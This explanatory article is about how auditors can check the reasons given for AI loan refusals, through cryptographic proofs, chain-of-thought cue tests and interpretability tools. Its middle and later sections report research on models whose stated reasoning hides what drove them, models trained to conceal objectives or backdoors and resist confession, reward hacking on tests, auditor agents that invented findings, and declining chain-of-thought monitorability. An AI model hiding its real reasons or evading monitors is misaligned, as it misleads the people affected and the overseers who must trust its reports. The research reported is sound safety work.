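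Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets about credit and income, with 14 to 23 inputs. The models were small: neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and forests of five or six trees. On a server with 64 processors, creating a proof for a neural network took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A lender that refuses 1,000 people a day would need up to 25 hours of server time for each day's proofs, so two such servers would be enough. Converting the neural networks' weights into numbers the proof software can handle reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

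They also tested a variant for applicants far from the cutoff. If the model refuses everyone similar to an applicant, standard LIME has no approvals to compare with the refusals, so its explanation can be empty. The variant first finds a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The resulting explanations matched the model at least as well as standard ones, but the average time per proof rose from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

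A valid proof shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly, so a proof can be valid even when LIME gives a bad reason. The commitment forces the lender to choose its method and settings once for everyone, but the lender can still choose ones that suit it. The proof also covers only the committed model, so a letter could come with a valid proof even if the real reason for the refusal was a fraud filter outside that model.

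Yadav and colleagues point out that ExpProof can't help if the provider has corrupted the model, and that preventing this requires a proof of how the provider trained it. Newer work supplies parts of such a proof. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves that a model was trained on a committed dataset with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, without revealing the data or the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training towards large language models and prevents the trainer from, for instance, swapping in other weights or claiming a result the committed model doesn't achieve. For larger models, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes lighter proofs that an answer came from the committed model, which leave a small, bounded chance that an answer from a different model passes.

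An auditor who has a proof of training must still judge whether the training data and procedure were acceptable. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a result validly proved for a fixed set of test cases may not hold for new ones, so test data must be independent of the model.

These proofs also need the provider's cooperation, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe such techniques as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted. A lender that wants to hide something has little reason to provide them voluntarily, but a regulator or a large customer could require them. Most applicants couldn't run the check themselves, but a consumer group could offer a website that runs it for them in a fraction of a second.

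### Checking what the letter leaves out

An auditor with a limited number of queries also has to decide which claims to test. If the auditor checks only the reasons the letter mentions, a provider that expects this can keep a factor from being tested by leaving it out.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses this incentive for explanations that list the factors behind a decision. If the checks depend on which factors the explanation lists, rewarding accuracy isn't enough to guarantee a truthful list. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the explanation removes the incentive to leave factors out, without adding checks. Results from tests with five language models on four benchmarks were consistent with this. The models didn't reliably work out the incentives for themselves, but they responded to them when the researchers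 spelled out the audit rule.

A company's lawyers will probably work out the incentives on their own. The lender's auditor might therefore spend 180 of 200 queries on the reasons in the letters and 20 on inputs drawn at random from all thirty, including those no letter has mentioned. She should tell the lender about this rule in advance, because it can only deter omissions the lender hasn't made yet, but keep secret which inputs are drawn.

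## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its own answers

Suppose the lender replaces its thirty-input model with a large language model that processes the whole application file, including bank statements and staff notes, and recommends approval or refusal with written reasons. An auditor would need to test these reasons before accepting them as evidence, even though the lender has them for every decision and they read like an experienced loan officer's.

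Many researchers treat a language model's chain of thought as a true account of its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain of thought. About 22% of the papers relied on this assumption, so their central claims would fail if it were false. Among papers on medicine, 14 out of 35 relied on it.

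The reasons a language model gives for its answers need a separate test because the model can write a plausible reason for a refusal whatever caused it. SHAP at least follows a fixed calculation that an auditor can repeat.

A model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first, because it then processes them while producing the answer. Reasons written afterwards may be false even for a trivial task. In an example that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined calculation with something like a lookup table, for instance for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup table.

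### The cue test

Most measurements of whether such reasons are faithful use the same procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue (many papers call it a hint) that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue pointed to.
4. Count how often the stated reasons in those cases mention the cue.

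The lender's auditor could take 400 applications that the model approved and add the line "The branch manager would turn this one down" to each file. Suppose the model now refuses 60 of them, and its reasons mention the manager's opinion in 15 of those refusals, or 25%. In the other 45, it gives reasons such as high debt or unstable income, although it approved the same applicants with the same debts and income without the added line.

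The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) = 25% ± 11 percentage points,

or roughly 14% to 36%. The interval is wide because only the 60 changed decisions count, not all 400 applications. If a second model mentioned the cue in 20 of 60 cases, she couldn't conclude that its reasons were any more faithful. To narrow the interval to about 21% to 29% she would need 600 changed decisions, and therefore about 4,000 applications.

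She can use the applicant's postcode or first name as the cue in the same way. If she has already tested pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, she has most of the data she needs. The pairs show whether the postcode changes decisions. Where it does, she can check whether the model's stated reasons include the postcode.

### What the test misses

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some decisions change by chance. Suppose the auditor runs the 400 files again without the manager's line and the model refuses 20 of them. About 20 of the 60 refusals in the main test would then probably have happened anyway, and the model's explanations for those wouldn't be expected to mention the manager. If all 15 mentions fall among the other 40, the true rate of mention is 37.5%. She can't tell from single runs which 40 these are, but she can run each file ten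 times with the line and ten times without, and keep the files that the model refuses clearly more often with it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released some of OpenAI's test sets with a filtering method that makes such estimates less sensitive to noise.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a mention. A model might write "the manager's view is noted, but the figures speak for themselves", which mentions the cue while denying its influence. Researchers usually leave this judgment to another language model, which can be poor at it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports that its grading model agreed with human readers 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions the grader reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Suppose, for example, that 16 of 100 replies mention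 the cue. A grader with these rates would find five of them, miss eleven, and wrongly count nine other replies. Its total of 14 would be close to the true number, but most of the mentions it reported would be false. With only 60 replies, the auditor should read them all herself.

The biggest gap is that she can only insert cues she has thought of. A model might be influenced by spelling mistakes or the order of the documents without anyone testing for it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. The lender's auditor could ask which of two applicants is the greater risk, then ask again with their files in the opposite order. If the model picks whoever comes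 first both times, citing one applicant's debts and then the other's short credit history, neither reason determined its answer.

Even a model that always mentions the cue may give other reasons that had no effect on its answer, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Measured rates

The test comes from a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now obsolete. They filled the prompt with multiple-choice questions whose correct answers all had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the next question, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

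Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes its design. The researchers added six types of cue to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

- **Sycophancy:** someone suggests an answer.
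- **Consistency:** the prompt presents an answer as the model's own earlier one.
- **Visual pattern:** marks such as black squares single out an option.
- **Metadata:** the answer appears in a piece of embedded code.
- **Grader hacking:** the prompt reveals how a grading program will score the answer.
- **Unethical information:** the prompt offers an answer that someone obtained improperly.

When a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a detailed explanation is complete. In another part of the study, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, led models to exploit cues more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

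Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of the six types of cue, making 41,832 runs in total. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that included one, or about 29%. The table also includes figures from an earlier study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues cite.

| Study | Model | Acknowledged the cue |
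|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

The rate at which a model acknowledges the cues that influenced its answers depends heavily on which cues the researchers use and how they grade the replies. The two rates reported for DeepSeek-R1 are 20 points apart. Across Young's 12 models, the rate was 53.9% for sycophancy cues and 35.5% for consistency cues. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A provider's claim that its model "discloses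 influences 90% of the time" therefore means little without the list of cues and the grading rules.

The newer results look better overall, but they come from open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026, so a lender that buys one of the strongest closed models can't assume a similar rate. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, a refused applicant sees only the final answer, so the auditor should run the cue test on the text that goes into the refusal letter.

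She may have no choice, because the model's reasoning itself is often unavailable. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared suppliers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted it by default. Summarizing adds another step at which the cue can be lost. If neither the summary nor the letter mentions the manager's opinion, the auditor can't tell whether the original reasoning did.

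### Is the written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought by itself is not an explanation. For an explanation to be faithful, they say, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every causally important factor, and the reasoning must be sound. A faithful explanation does not have to describe every internal computation.

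Barez and colleagues find violations of all four. Besides the cue tests, they describe models that correct their own errors without saying so. A model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might write that the third side is 16, then add 13 instead and get the correct total of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33, so something outside the text must have produced the answer. They think this happens partly because these networks run many computations at the same time, some of them separate routes to the same answer, while a text can describe only one route at a time.

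Zaman and Srivastava object that the cue test confuses leaving something out with getting it wrong. In their main experiments with three small models, the test classified at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced those texts with three dots. For one model and type of cue, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the text must have contributed to the answer in those cases. The share of answers that changed was above 20% in many settings, though it was low for one of the three models.

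Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* replies would mention the cue. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% with 16 replies, while the other two stayed below 50%. For cues in metadata or black squares, more replies made little difference. They take the increase as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is weak evidence, because the chance of at least one mention can't fall as the number of replies grows. If each reply independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance for 16 replies would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but an applicant who gets one letter would still have only a 13% chance of seeing the cue mentioned.

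Their analysis of how the cue takes effect is stronger. They separate a direct effect, in which the cue changes the answer by itself, from an indirect one, in which it changes the reasoning text and the text changes the answer. To measure them, they combine the question with and without the cue with the reasoning text written in each condition. For one loan application, the results might look like this:

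| Manager's opinion in the file | Reasoning text used | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without it | 20% |
| Yes | Written without it | 35% |
| No | Written with it | 45% |

The direct effect is 15 points (35 − 20) and the indirect effect is 25 points (45 − 20). With the professor's opinion as the cue, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning texts never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers and was not just made up afterwards.

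But this makes the omission worse in a refusal letter. In the example, the manager's remark leads the model to write a gloomier account of the applicant's debts, and that account leads to the refusal. Her debts do contribute to the decision, but she would more likely have got the loan without the remark. When such a remark turns an approval into a refusal, it's hard to see why it wouldn't count as a principal reason. A letter that mentions only her debts is then inadequate, whether one calls it unfaithful or merely incomplete.

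### Tasks that need written steps

Other researchers defend chain of thought as a way to catch misbehaviour, which doesn't require it to be complete. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call such monitoring imperfect but promising, and warn that it may be fragile. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) compares the text to a scratchpad. A person who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results, and anyone who reads them learns a lot about how she did it. On this view, a model's written reasoning is informative when the task is too hard to do without it.

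Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks. Arav Dhoot repeated their work on 11 models from six families. The models followed simple cues without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but did so at close to the baseline rate when the cues required computation. For example, such a cue might give the answer only as the result of a calculation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

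One weakness of the argument is that a model can need the extra text without needing its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. In other experiments they cite, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. An improvement from "thinking step by step" therefore doesn't prove that the content of the steps caused it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also finds that a model's need for written steps doesn't guarantee that monitoring will succeed.

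The other weak point is that models can do more and more tasks without written steps. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Reasoning without writing improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and also with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

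Other recent evidence also suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects results that link better text prediction to better unwritten reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, reports that reading the reasoning is substantially less effective for this model than for its predecessor. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

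The defence isn't very strong for lending. A current language model can probably read a loan file and choose between approval and refusal without writing a word, so it may not need the written reasoning. The auditor can partly check this by switching the reasoning off, if the supplier allows it, and comparing the decisions. If 97% of them stay the same, the lender can't argue that the model needed the written steps to decide, although the model may reach the same decision by a different route when it can't write. The auditor can also delete or rewrite single steps, but Barez and colleagues warn that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Removing inputs from an application has the same drawback.

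Monitoring and explaining also have to meet different standards. Text that reveals only some of a system's misconduct is still useful for monitoring, but a lender must give the applicant the principal reasons every time it refuses an application. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chain of thought for monitoring and communication, so the disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Their conclusion is right for an auditor judging refusal letters, who shouldn't accept the model's stated reasons without further checks.

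### Remedies

One remedy is to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This improved monitoring for all three models they tested, whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor by earlier training. The result is promising for monitoring, but a reader can predict a decision well from reasoning that leaves out its cause. If a model wrote about debts whenever it was about to refuse someone because of her postcode, a reader could predict those refusals without learning that the postcode caused them.

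Developers could also disclose more about how well their models can be monitored. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators give warnings at once, monitoring first failed at the earliest unmet condition. A lender could ask its supplier for these figures before buying a model, although they would cover monitoring in general rather than loan decisions.

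An auditor can learn more by testing the reason the letter gives. If the reason is "high debt", she lowers the debts in the file, runs the model 20 times on the original file and 20 times on the changed one, and compares the number of refusals. She has to change the debts everywhere they appear, including the bank statements and any staff notes, or the file will contradict itself. This takes more work than testing a thirty-input model, but it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

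The lender can avoid much of the problem by making the decision with a scorecard, calculating the principal reasons from the points, and using the language model only to put those reasons into plain English. The auditor would then compare each letter with the calculated reasons, which is a much easier check.

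## Examining a model's internals for an explanation

The reasons a language model writes can leave out what changed its answer, so an auditor may want to look for the reasons in the model's computation. Suppose the lender runs an open-weight model on its own servers and gives the auditor white-box access. She can record every activation while the model processes the refused applicant's file, but the activations are just long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe these numbers, and the calculations connecting them, in terms people can understand.

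An auditor can check a stated reason, such as high debt, without examining the model's internals, by changing the debt figure in the file and seeing whether the output changes. But such tests cover only the influences she has thought of, and examining the internals might reveal others.

### What the tools do

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. The auditor might take 2,000 loan files, half of them from applicants under 30, and record the few thousand numbers that one layer of the model produces for each file. She finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sums separate younger applicants from older ones, and tests the probe on files she held back. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the layer contains information about age. Developers already build probes for monitoring. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability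 company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score.

With a probe, the auditor has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns from the first one's activations, finds its own. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations a as a weighted sum of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

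Each d is a feature, and the matching f is its strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word, so the auditor gets a short list of active features. Usually, another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and gives it a label, such as "overdue payments".

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single input. Researchers first identify the features, then trace the circuits through which they interact to produce the output (Anthropic, 2025). In a graph for the loan file, arrows might run from "overdue payments" to "unreliable borrower" and from there to the word "refuse", each with a number for the strength of the link.

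An intervention changes the activations and records what happens to the output. The auditor can push them along a direction v, which researchers call steering, or remove that direction:

steering: a′ = a + αv

removal: a′ = a − (a·v)v, where v has length 1

If the model refuses the applicant in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 30 of 100 after the auditor removes the direction that her probe for age found, that direction affects the decision.

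| Tool | What a good result supports | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | This layer contains information about the applicant's age | The probe works on new files, and much better than one built on a network with random weights |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature labelled "overdue payments" was active on this file | The label predicts which new passages activate the feature |
| Attribution graph | The model may have reached the refusal by this route | Switching off a feature on the route changes the real model's output as the graph predicts |
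| Intervention | Changing this direction changes the decision on this file | Random directions of the same size have less effect, and the model still writes normally |

### The hidden-objectives exercise

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether people could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the separate model that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

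According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams identified the objective partly by inspecting active features with sparse autoencoders, one of several techniques in the exercise. Another technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when answering. Three successes in four therefore show that an audit using several methods can work, but not how much the autoencoders contributed.

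One model and four teams are also a very small sample, and the same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a different exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Replacing the teams with agents

In 2025 Bricken and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models of their own, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or opposing AI regulation. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold ordinary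 conversations with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
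| Continuing a reply whose opening words the helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the internals. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four points. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

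The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model wrote code that handled only the specific test cases it had to pass. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A human auditor might have made the connection, so the study's percentages partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as an auditor.

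The agent used the internals well on a model that opposed AI regulation. It found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. After seeing features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked the model about AI policy, and the answers confirmed its suspicion. But the best black-box tools found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

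Every model in this benchmark has something to find, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report a problem in a harmless one. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditing agent by rewarding it for results. With simple rewards, it learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by comparing pairs of investigations and including harmless models in the training. The final agent, also based on Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Any lender or auditor who buys an automated audit should ask for the false-alarm score as well as the quality score.

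### Hidden rules over ten fields

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions much closer to a loan refusal than hidden loyalties are. It trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a secret rule that used between one and four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation citing other fields, and some to give no explanation.

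An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, inferred a rule and predicted further decisions. The table shows how often it was right, depending on what else it received.

| Extra information | Models trained to give no explanation | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
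| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the gradient-based methods helped the agent consistently, and they helped it more with identifying the fields than with identifying the whole rule. Relevance patching raised its score for naming the right fields from 61.6 out of 100 without explanations to 78.4. This improvement matters more to the lender's auditor than the modest gain in accuracy, because a refusal letter lists factors but not thresholds.

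Zhong and colleagues also found why the other tools failed. Gradient scores depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule, while scores from several other tools depended mainly on which field it was. Autoencoder features separated the rule's fields from the rest no better than chance. In the loan case, a feature labelled "debt" would probably be active on every file that mentions debts, including the files of applicants the model approves.

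The gains were largest when the agent saw only three decisions, and shrank as it saw more. That weakens the case for using these tools here, because an auditor who has the weights can run the model thousands of times on inputs she chooses, so she rarely has too few decisions to study.

The tests may also underrate some tools, which might work better on models that training hasn't damaged. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the *Pando* models' general abilities, and retrained 80 of them by a gentler method. The more a model's abilities recovered, the more useful the logit lens became, a tool that translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they make most likely. This is only a correlation.

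Wang and colleagues then planted biases in models that answer medical questions. The models chose lower doses for Asian patients, chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, or diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis. An auditing agent tried to identify the bias in 163 versions, and a judge scored its answers from 1 to 5. All three internal tools helped the agent identify the racial bias, but steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21. A lender's auditor looking for discrimination therefore can't assume that a tool that exposed one kind of bias will expose another.

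### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers planted all of these behaviours by training a model further on a narrow task, which may leave unusually clear traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, a model misread a short function that returns random numbers. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

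They turned thousands of such experiments into a test. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools:

- a sparse autoencoder
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

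None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When a change affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of a cause in only 0.6% of cases. The agent could only read the activations, so the result doesn't cover interventions.

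*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports more success with a tool made of two copies of the model. One copy turns activations into text, the other turns the text back into activations, and both are trained to make the reconstructed activations match the originals. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers corroborated this with other methods.

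These results are compatible. The tool is good at tasks like detecting that a model represents the idea of being tested, but finding out whether that idea changed a particular answer requires an experiment. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments on prompts cost only $1–2 per behaviour.

### Traces the model doesn't use

A language model that reads a loan file will probably represent the applicant's age, neighbourhood and perhaps ethnicity, because the text contains clues to them. A probe can find this information whether or not it affects the decision. Harabor, Ye and colleagues give a recent example in *Ghost Hunt*. They studied 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. They tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along a direction from a known probe-based method for detecting backdoored models, but this worked no better than steering in random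 directions. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so an auditor who sees fewer refusals should check that the model hasn't become incoherent.

Some findings don't reflect anything the model has learned. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions. Their analysis, a common one at the time, didn't correct for running many tests at once. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An auditor who searches 50,000 features for signs of bias will almost certainly find a few that look suspicious. She should run the same search on a random network and test the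 suspicious features on files she didn't use to find them.

The tools also cover only part of the computation. An autoencoder's features add up to an approximation of the activations, and whatever it leaves out could have affected the decision. Attribution graphs also take a lot of work to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan file can contain thousands. The paper also reported that some apparent mechanisms may come from the tools and not from the model. AI agents could speed up the interpretation, but they would need the same checks against false findings.

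Finally, the auditor chooses the layer, the files and the threshold for calling a feature active. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their autoencoder and activation oracle in several stages before an agent could use it. Two careful auditors could choose differently and report different features for the same refusal. As with faithfulness metrics, the auditor should commit to these settings before seeing the results.

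### Reading single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks with more concepts than neurons pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He adds that these figures depend on thresholds and on what counts as one job.

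If he is right, an auditor could study the model directly instead of an approximation of it. Later work gives him some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model of the same family and had agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing circuits through neurons requires no more components than tracing them through autoencoder features.

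In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when it activates didn't mention the name, so an auditor who relied on that description would have missed what the neuron does.

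Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests some uses. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The same comparison could help audit a lender that has trained an open-weight model on its own past decisions. The auditor could look for the neurons that changed most and check whether any of them respond to neighbourhoods or names.

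Critics doubt that this solves the main problem. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also provides contrary evidence. It found that combinations of neurons explained an older image network more completely and more understandably than single neurons did.

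Scale is the more serious difficulty for an auditor. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The 8% that Tigges and colleagues kept comes to 320 neurons per layer for each token, so a loan file of 3,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers would involve about 38 million activations. Even with a correct label for every activation, the auditor would still not know which ones led to the refusal.

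Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything in a model. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of particular incidents. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on which factors in the context drove a model's decision. The auditor is asking the same question about the refusal, and she can hope for a partial answer without understanding the whole network.

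### What the auditor could write about the loan

Suppose the autoencoder shows that a feature labelled "recent immigrants" is active on the applicant's address, a link nobody had thought to test. The auditor removes the feature's direction and runs the file 100 times, and refusals fall from 80 to 45. When she instead removes each of 20 random directions of the same size, refusals stay between 74 and 85. She then replaces the address throughout the file with one in another district, without altering the model's internals, and gets 40 refusals.

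She could responsibly write: "For this file and this version of the model, replacing the address lowered the refusal rate from 80% to 40%. Tests on the model's internals suggest that an association between the address and recent immigration contributed to this difference." The evidence for the first sentence comes from changing the file, which requires no interpretability tool. The second sentence depends on the feature's label, so the report should include the passages that activate the feature and the results for random directions.

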